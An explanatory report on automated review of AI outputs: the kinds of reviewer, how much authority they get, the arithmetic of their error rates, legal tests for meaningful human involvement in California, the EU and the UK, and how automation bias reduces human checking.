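# Whether automated review of AI outputs should inform or replace human decisions

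## What automated review of AI output is, and how much it can decide

Automated review of AI output means using an automated system to check what an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a piece of code or an action that a software agent proposes to take. Organisations use it to catch factual errors, unsafe content, bugs and breaches of policy. The verdict can be a pass, a flag, a block, a score or a written criticism. In some organisations a person reads the verdict and decides what happens to the output, while in others the verdict takes effect automatically. Software companies, standards bodies and researchers disagree about which arrangement is right.

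*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions from a short fee sheet. The sheet lists a $10 monthly fee for a checking account, a 1% charge on international transfers and a 23.99% charge on late credit-card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the assistant drafts a reply giving it as 23.99%. That figure is the charge for late payments, and the sheet doesn't list a transaction charge for credit cards.

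The assistant is the producing system, the AI whose output needs checking. The automated reviewer is a second system that compares the draft with the fee sheet and returns a verdict, in this case a score between 0 and 1. The AWS example includes only these two systems, but a bank could add an employee who reads the draft and the verdict before the customer sees anything.

### Kinds of reviewer

The simplest reviewers are fixed rules and tests. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, lists formatting, type errors and dependency policy among the things rules can check in code. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they can only check requirements that someone can write down exactly. A rule that every figure in a reply must appear on the fee sheet would pass the bank's faulty draft, since 23.99% appears there.

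Trained classifiers, such as content filters, are models that have learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes filters that grade text from safe to high severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

A language model can also act as judge or critic. It reads the output together with instructions and reference material, and returns a score, a preference between two candidates or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the output under review, *C* is the context supplied with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. The verdict can depend only on *x*, *C* and what the model learned in training. Such a judge could well catch the late-payment mix-up, but it would have no way to detect that the fee sheet itself was a year out of date.

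Reviewing agents can look things up before they return a verdict. You et al. list search engines, Python interpreters and theorem provers among the tools these agents use, and such an agent could query the bank's live fee database. When You et al. compared five agentic reviewers on three benchmarks, the gains from this extra work were uneven. However, those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with preferences, so they are a weak test of how well a reviewer finds missing evidence.

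### Five degrees of authority

The kind of reviewer doesn't determine how much its verdict decides. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action. They describe how five designs would handle the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, with the user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

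The same separation holds for reviewers, and commercial products offer it as a setting. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a block mode, which replaces the output with a standard message, and a detect mode, which only reports, so that a customer can look for false alarms and misses before switching blocking on. Microsoft's check for unsupported claims can similarly either return the start and end positions of the doubtful passage or block the answer. For AI agents, however, Microsoft's preview version offers only blocking.

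Between a remark and a final decision there is room for several arrangements. Five degrees cover most of them.

At the first level, the automated reviewer comments and a person decides. The bank's employee opens every draft and sends, corrects or discards it. Beside this draft, the employee finds a note that 23.99% is the late-payment charge. *Paper Pilot* (2026) takes this approach in a system for writing scientific manuscripts with AI help. It separates "advisory review" from "authorizing review" and reserves authorizing review for the manuscript's owner. The owner can reject any recommendation, and must override the reviewer where it misrepresents a cited source or approves an unsupported claim.

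At the second level, the reviewer flags cases for attention. The employee is still responsible for every draft, but the credit-card reply is now at the top of the queue, while hundreds of others are unflagged. If the employee has time to read only the flagged drafts, the reviewer has in practice approved the rest, even though the bank never gave it that power.

At the third degree, the reviewer sets a default that takes effect unless a person changes it. The system holds the credit-card reply and discards it at the end of the day unless the employee releases it, and it sends replies with good scores after ten minutes unless the employee stops them.

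At the fourth degree, the reviewer decides the clear cases and escalates the doubtful ones. The bank might send every reply that scores above 0.9, block every reply that scores below 0.5, and pass the rest to the employee. If the credit-card reply scores 0.3, it is blocked without the employee seeing it. The automated review then replaces the employee's decision for most replies and informs it for the rest.

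At the fifth, the reviewer decides everything. AWS's tool works this way in block mode. With a threshold of 0.7, it blocks any reply that scores lower and the customer gets a prepared message instead. An employee may read the logs afterwards. A low-scoring reply can still reach the customer if the application streams text as the model writes it, because the result of the relevance check may arrive only after the whole reply has gone out.

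### Measuring a reviewer

How much authority an automated reviewer should have depends partly on how often it lets bad output through and how often it stops good output. Suppose the bank's assistant drafts 10,000 replies, of which 10 are bad. The reviewer stops 8 of the bad replies and 40 of the good ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
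| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that it lets through, here 20%. The false block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it stops, here 40 out of 9,990, or about 0.4%. If the reviewer only flags outputs, each flag counts as a stop.

These look like respectable figures. Yet only 8 of the 48 stopped replies were bad, so one stop in six is right. The reason is that bad replies are rare, and 0.4% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a tiny one. In general,

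share of stops that are right = *p*·*r* / (*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*),

where *p* is the base rate (the share of all outputs that are bad), *r* is recall and *f* is the false block rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI behaviour, uses this formula to score monitors at the base rates they would meet in deployment. The base rate matters enormously. If 1,000 of the 10,000 replies were bad, the same reviewer would catch 800 and wrongly stop about 36, and some 96% of its stops would be right.

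Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The bank's reviewer is right about 9,958 replies, or 99.6%. A reviewer that passed every reply would be right about 9,990, or 99.9%, but it would be useless because it would catch no bad replies. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can reach 99% accuracy on rare events while detecting none of them.

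People are bad at this arithmetic, which matters if a person has to weigh the automated reviewer's verdict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the standard medical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without one. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians have mistakenly answered 80%. An employee who knows that the reviewer catches 80% of bad replies could make the same mistake and assume that each flag is 80% likely to be right.

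The harm from a false alarm also depends on the reviewer's authority. At the second degree, the employee spends some time reading the 40 wrongly stopped replies. At the fifth, 40 customers get no answer to their questions, and the bank may never find out that the replies were fine.

Measuring these rates requires cases that people have also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a sample labelled by both people and the reviewer. In their main example, the reviewer passes 30% of bad answers and stops 10% of good ones. By their formula, it would pass 60% of the answers from a system that is right half the time, and 84% of the answers from a system that is right nine times in ten. The raw pass rate therefore overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. The two error rates can be used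 to correct for this, but in one of their calculations it took about 200 human-labelled cases to narrow the uncertainty to a range ten percentage points wide. An organisation that wants to know how well the reviewer is doing therefore needs some human judgment, even if the reviewer decides everything.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated reviewer states 90% confidence in each of a hundred verdicts, about ninety of them are correct. The fourth degree of authority depends most on calibration, because the reviewer's confidence can determine which cases reach a person. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes language-model judges as systematically overconfident. A bank that escalated only such a judge's low-confidence verdicts would fail to escalate some cases in which the judge was close to guessing.

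Newer models are better calibrated when given the right instructions. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, took an ordinary judging prompt and added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and a request to argue for both answers before choosing. On tasks that ask whether a source supports a text, which is close to the bank's problem, the calibration error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. Models from before 2025 became noticeably less accurate under the same instructions. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the model and prompt used to measure it, and the bank would need to measure again whenever it changed either.

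### More output than people can read

An employee who spends one minute on each of the bank's 10,000 replies needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Checking only the 48 that the automated reviewer stopped takes less than an hour. Most of the pressure to give automated reviewers more authority comes from this difference, which grows as AI systems produce more.

Programmers were early to face AI that produces work faster than people can review it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, drawing on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at one large software company. GitLab, which has a commercial interest in the matter, says that a single human check before new code goes in "stops scaling", and recommends layers of fixed rules, AI review and selective human judgment. *The Age of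 AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes the same shortage of human review in research and proposes three tiers: automated checks of consistency, format and basic statistics; human inspection of random samples and of whatever the checks flag; and full human evaluation where the stakes are high.

Proposals of this kind divide the work. Two simpler answers avoid having to divide it.

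One approach is to always have a person review AI output. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a Linux operating system. Both require human review of every pull request (a proposed change to a body of code), for security and because a human should be responsible. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

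The other answer is to always use the more accurate judge. If the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the employee, letting the employee overrule it will on average make the bank's replies worse. Feng and colleagues accept that when the material is too complicated for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the AI would have avoided. In an extreme case, the software company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to Newman and colleagues.

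Accuracy alone can mislead, though, because the reviewer that passes everything scores higher than the one that catches eight bad replies in ten. The bank would have to decide how many unanswered customers are as bad as one customer who gets a wrong fee. A person kept in the process must also be able to do something about problems. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. They warn that an organisation that supplies neither creates an illusion of control, in which the person carries the responsibility for harm without being able to prevent it.

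## When a person has made the decision

An employee can sign every decision an organisation makes without influencing any of them. A person has formal authority over a decision when the organisation's rules assign them to sign it, and effective authority when judging the case differently would have changed the outcome. Laws in California, the UK and the European Union rely on a similar distinction when they place duties or prohibitions on decisions in which no person has taken a real part.

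### Three clerks

Suppose the bank also uses AI to handle credit card applications. The producing system reads each application and drafts a letter approving or refusing it. The automated reviewer compares the draft with the applicant's file and the bank's lending policy, and scores it from 0 to 1. The software recommends sending every draft that scores 0.7 or more and reversing the decision in the rest. A clerk's name goes at the bottom of each letter. Three clerks have 1,000 applications each, and they work in different ways.

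The rubber-stamping clerk accepts every recommendation without opening a file. The clerk has the power to change any letter by pressing a different button, but nothing in the files could lead the clerk to use it. If the producing system misread an income of $60,000 as $6,000 and the automated reviewer missed the mistake, the clerk would still send the refusal. Effective authority therefore requires both judgment that responds to the case and the power to act on that judgment. A clerk who studies every file but whose manager forbids changes also lacks effective authority, because that clerk has the judgment without the power.

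The reading clerk opens each file, weighs it against the lending policy and happens to agree with the recommendation all 1,000 times. The bank's records look the same for this clerk as for the rubber-stamping one, but the reading clerk would probably have caught the misread income and approved the card. A clerk's override rate is therefore poor evidence of who is deciding, since a low rate can mean that the clerk isn't looking or that the recommendations are good. The bank would learn more from how long the clerk spends on each file, or from what the clerk does with a file with a known mistake.

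Most real clerks probably fall somewhere between these two. People tend to favour an automated recommendation once they have seen it, so a clerk who reads every file might reverse a glaring mistake but let a borderline one stand.

The flags-only clerk carefully reads and decides the 50 cases that scored below 0.7. The software sends the other 950 letters under the clerk's name. If the refusal with the misread income scored 0.9, no person looked at it. The clerk has effective authority over only the 50 decisions, however carefully they read those files, and formal authority over the other 950. The manager who set the threshold at 0.7 determined how many files the clerk would see, but didn't judge any applicant.

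### California's three conditions

California has written a similar distinction into its privacy regulations. They cover computer systems that handle personal information and either replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), a law firm's summary. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

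- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The duties apply to significant decisions, which are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must carry out a risk assessment, notify the consumer beforehand and let the consumer opt out. On request, it must also explain the technology's logic and the outcome. The state gave final approval on 23 September 2025, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027.

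A credit card is a lending service, so the bank's decisions would count as significant. The rubber-stamping clerk may well know what a score of 0.7 means and has the authority to change the letter, but doesn't analyse anything, so fails the second condition. The reading clerk, with suitable training, meets all three. Opening the file matters because someone who read only the score and the reviewer's written reasons would have analysed the output without the other relevant information. The flags-only clerk is involved in 50 decisions, and the bank makes the other 950 without human involvement.

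California's regulations don't say how long a person must spend on a case. An earlier draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions. Before the regulations became final, critics objected that changing this to "replace" would let companies escape the rules with minimal human involvement, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Some asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The Agency declined, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

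Businesses complained that reading all the relevant information might be impossible. They proposed that a reviewer need only be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without checking each one. The Agency rejected this as well, though it said that a reviewer need not go through "all" information. On this reading, a clerk who gives each file four seconds is unlikely to count as involved, regardless of the job description. The Agency calls its test a "performance-based standard", and it is fairly close to effective authority. But it still tests what the person did, and a clerk can meet it without ever having changed an outcome.

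### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, goes further than notice and an opt-out. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples of a decision with a similarly significant effect.

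Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Rijo notes that EU data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

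The same authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The bank's decisions therefore still fall under Article 22 when the clerk only rubber-stamps them. Adding an automated reviewer doesn't change this, however good it is, because a decision made by one system and checked by another is still solely automated.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Part of the fine is for telling drivers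 too little about the process.

Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that people now take part in these decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). A suspension falls outside Article 22 only if those people do more than confirm the software's decision.

Sometimes one company produces a score and another company acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether someone will repay. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general account. It maintained that it supplied information and the bank made the decision.

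In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against that position in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making the decision, because the agency knew how the score was produced and the bank would usually be unable to explain it.

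Under the ruling, a company that supplies an assessment can be the one making the decision if its assessment effectively determines the outcome. If the bank bought its credit assessments from an outside company and the clerk confirmed them all without real review, that company could also be making automated decisions, even though the bank signs the letters.

The case for the reading clerk is weaker here than under the Californian test. The clerk agreed in all thousand cases, which looks much like the pattern the German court described. To show that the clerk did not draw strongly on the score, the bank would need other evidence, such as notes on what the clerk considered in each file. The 950 cases that the flags-only clerk did not read are solely automated, and the bank needs one of the three exceptions for each.

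It is less clear how the ruling applies to an automated reviewer's own verdict. The reviewer's 0.7 assesses a draft, whereas SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, so a court might not treat the 0.7 as a decision about the applicant. This probably makes little difference to the bank, because the draft itself evaluates the applicant.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the amendments, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights network. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that month that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. The existing article therefore still applies.

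### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

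The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British bank could therefore keep its clerk who rubber-stamps decisions, provided it treated those decisions as automated and offered the safeguards. It would break the law if it withheld the safeguards because the clerk had signed.

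On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on what makes human involvement in a decision meaningful. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should examine the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision an organisation makes about someone, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

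In one example from the guidance, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In another, a factory's software predicts each worker's productivity and sets their pay for every shift. The pay decision is solely automated because nobody reviews the result. In a third, a bank's decision on whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit is also solely automated, because a person looks at the case only when the customer challenges the outcome.

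The clerk who reads the files resembles the human resources manager. The record the ICO recommends would distinguish this clerk from the one who rubber-stamps, whose approval is the "token gesture" the draft warns against. For the clerk who opens only flagged files, the relevant passage is the one on spot checks, where the ICO says ad hoc checks aren't enough because some decisions are never checked. A reviewer's flags are a better guide than chance to where the mistakes are, but the 950 applicants whose files nobody opened are in the same position as people whom a spot check missed.

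The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. If a system sends each refusal after ten minutes unless a clerk stops it, no one is meaningfully involved in a refusal that goes out while the clerk is busy with something else.

The draft also covers people who do their work before a decision is made. Building a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. However, when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the person who made the rule made the decision, because the software doesn't evaluate anything about the customer. A fixed rule that rejects applications from under-18s might also count as a person's decision, while a model that estimates whether an applicant will repay makes its own decision.

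The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator had indicated it would publish a final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September. On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions among its next steps. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

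### Article 14 of the AI Act

The tests so far sort decisions by whether a person made them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, whether or not a person makes each decision. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely too much on the output.

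This duty is mainly about design, so it doesn't distinguish the clerk who rubber-stamps the score from the clerk who reads the file. Both could be using the same software. If the screen shows the file next to the score, explains what the score can't detect and has a working button for changing the decision, the supplier may have met its duty even though one of the clerks never looks at the file. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that knowingly left oversight to a clerk who rubber-stamps would have trouble meeting that requirement.

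The flags-only arrangement is common in recruitment, which the Act treats as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process in which software extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the final decision. The recruiters can effectively decide on everyone on the shortlist, but the software has rejected everyone else unless the recruiters also review the applicants it left off. To oversee those rejections, they would need to be able to open those applicants' files and return someone to the shortlist.

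None of this binds the bank yet. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so a bank that installs its credit software before then could run it for years outside Article 14.

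### What oversight needs in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) examines why people who formally supervise automated systems often fail to affect what the systems do. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work and does not interpret the law. The system must give the person a means of intervening, and the person must have the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions. The person must also have agency, meaning that they can really override the system when they should, and intentions that fit the role.

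Reviewers can lack agency even when they have formal authority, as happened in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes, which left advisers in those offices with almost no effective authority, however carefully they read the file.

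Fitting intentions are the one EDPS condition that the Californian and British lists don't mention. The EDPS illustrates it with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records with welfare claims to identify overpayments. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override its debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, which their employer encouraged by rewarding volume. These staff would also fail the other tests, since they didn't analyse the cases, but the EDPS's condition draws attention to the targets that led to this. Replacing the staff would not have helped much if the targets had stayed.

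The EDPS also recommends that organisations presume a system is operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the classification.

The presumption is sensible for the bank because it can't tell from its records whether a clerk reads the cases or rubber-stamps them. Until it has better evidence, the bank should hold the software to the standard it would need to meet if no clerk were there. The presumption is already accurate for the 950 cases left unread by the clerk who reads only flagged ones.

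### Checking that falls outside these laws

Most automated review of AI output doesn't involve a significant decision about anyone. The bank's assistant gave a customer wrong information when it quoted the late-payment charge as a transaction charge, but it didn't evaluate the customer or refuse them anything. Blocking or sending that reply would therefore normally fall outside the Californian, British and EU tests for automated decisions. Reviewing a pull request is usually even further outside them, because it concerns code. The European Commission's summary page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring software among the high-risk uses, but not ordinary customer-service answers or code review.

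Under these tests, a software company may therefore forbid people to review its code, as StrongDM does. Other law may still apply to the finished product, particularly if the code becomes part of a credit-scoring system. But the company and its customers can decide whether a person reads each change before it is added to the code.

AI agents are harder to classify. One commenter told the California Privacy Protection Agency that its rules might cover agents that automate routine business tasks. The Agency replied that the rules apply only to the extent that a business uses such a tool to make a significant decision about a consumer.

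In the UK, the regulator asked for evidence on agents in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects an agent's level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice and cites human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging approach. These expectations come from general duties, such as keeping personal data secure, and can apply even when the agent makes no significant decision.

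These rules can apply to some of an agent's actions and not others. Only the general duties apply when it tidies a customer database, but if it then freezes a customer's account on suspicion of fraud, the ICO might regard that as a significant decision. The bank would then need either a person who had meaningfully reviewed the freeze beforehand or a way for the customer to challenge it.

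## Whether a second automated check makes people check less

A clerk can have the time, training and authority to change a letter and still read it less carefully because an automated reviewer has already passed it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's recommendations and neglect other evidence, even when that evidence is right. If this bias is strong enough, adding an automated reviewer to a person's work will let more bad output through.

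The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong verdict, as when the bank's reviewer flags an accurate reply about the monthly fee and the employee discards it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the reviewer didn't flag. If the reviewer had given a good score to the reply with the 23.99% charge, the employee might have sent it without looking at the fee sheet.

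Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than an attitude, so an employee who distrusts the automated reviewer can still over-rely on it to save time. The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which people ignore correct advice, perhaps because the system has been wrong before. If a bank warns its employees too strongly about the reviewer's mistakes, they may override it when it is right.

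### The 1999 flight experiment

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

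Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six events when it should have, and gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the wrong prompts about 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students seem to have known that the aid was fallible and watched the instruments less anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's longer report to NASA, records that they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

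Students who had the aid still did better overall, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, but about 2 fewer on the unprompted events and 4 fewer on the wrong prompts. A bank that counted every error equally would keep such an aid. However, the aid also introduced errors that the other students hardly ever made, and a bank would want to know how serious those were.

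Trained pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, but they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

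A second person may not help much. Skitka's report also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flight task, and the pairs missed just as many events that the aid hadn't announced. Training affected how often people followed wrong prompts, but not how often they missed these events. A bank that required two signatures to counter automation bias could end up with two people who both assume the automated reviewer has looked.

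People sometimes rely too little on automation. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged each case with help from a fairly accurate aid that gave its own answer and a level of certainty. They underused the aid, and combined its judgment with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, because these participants had to judge every case, whereas the students in the flight simulator could wait for a prompt.

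### When a reviewer makes matters worse

Whether the reviewer helps overall depends on three quantities: the share of errors a person catches working alone (*h*), the share the reviewer flags (its recall, *r*), and the share the person catches of the errors the reviewer passed (*k*). Assume for now that the person acts on every correct flag.

Without a reviewer, a share 1 − *h* of the errors slips through. With one, an error slips through only if the reviewer misses it and the person then misses it too, which happens to a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*). The reviewer does harm when

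(1 − *r*)(1 − *k*) > 1 − *h*.

Dividing both sides by 1 − *k* and rearranging gives

*r* < (*h* − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

Suppose the bank's assistant produces 100 bad replies. An employee working alone catches 60 of them, so *h* = 0.6 and 40 reach customers. After the bank adds a reviewer, the employee catches only one in five of the bad replies that it passes, so *k* = 0.2. The result depends on the reviewer's recall:

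| Reviewer's recall | Reviewer catches | Employee catches | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 14 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 4 | 16 |

The break-even recall is 0.5. A reviewer with a recall of 0.3 catches 30 bad replies, but the employee now catches 14 instead of 60, so the total falls from 60 to 44. The bank could easily miss this, because its logs would show the 30 catches but not the errors that the employee used to find and now misses.

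If the employee stays alert and *k* remains at 0.6, the break-even recall is zero and any reviewer helps. If the employee stops reading the replies that the reviewer passes, like the clerk who opens only flagged files, *k* is zero and the break-even recall equals *h*. The reviewer then has to be at least as good at finding errors as the employee was alone.

In code review, automated tools may not meet that standard. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether acting on a tool's comments fixed issues found in the code's original reviews. All the tools scored well below human reviewers, though they often wrote more comments. The test may favour people, since people took part in the reviews that produced the issues, and the results date from March 2026, so newer tools may do better. But a team that used one of those tools and read only what it flagged would probably have caught less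 than before.

A reviewer also needs higher recall to help a skilled employee. If the employee alone catches 90 of the 100 bad replies and *k* is again 0.2, the break-even recall rises to 0.875. With the reviewer whose recall is 0.8, which greatly helped the weaker employee, 16 bad replies get through, compared with 10 when the skilled employee works alone. A reviewer can therefore improve an organisation's average results while making its best employees' work worse.

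The calculation favors the reviewer by assuming that people act on every correct flag. If they act on only a share *a* of correct flags, the break-even recall becomes (*h* − *k*) / (*a* − *k*). In the original example, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.57 when *a* is 0.9. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the time people spend on false flags.

The calculation also treats *k* as fixed, though it may depend on how good the reviewer is. Suppose the bank improves the reviewer's recall from 0.5 to 0.6, and so the employee stops reading the replies it passes. Forty bad replies still reach customers, as many as before. The bank therefore has to measure *k* again when it changes the reviewer, because higher recall doesn't show whether the employee and the reviewer together catch more bad replies.

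### Why people catch fewer of the errors that remain

One reason for a low *k* is that people relax when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The flight experiment isolates this effect quite well because the experimenters chose which events the aid would miss. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those events, so they weren't unusually hard to notice. Students with the aid noticed 59%, and having the aid caused the drop.

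Putting these figures into the formula gives a break-even recall of about 0.93. The aid announced 94% of events. If the six unprompted events were typical of the rest, even this high recall was barely enough to make up for the drop in people's attention.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured attention by tracking where people looked. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Pilots with no automated alerts spent 13% of their time looking at the gauges, while those with alerts that never failed spent 5.7%. Looking less is sensible if the alerts really are perfect.

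Another group of pilots had alerts that missed three failures in ten, and the experimenters told them that the system tended to miss failures. These pilots looked at the gauges 18.6% of the time, more than pilots with no alerts. But when they were busy with a target, they detected only 58% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots without alerts. In a group whose alert errors were mostly false alarms, busy pilots detected 42%.

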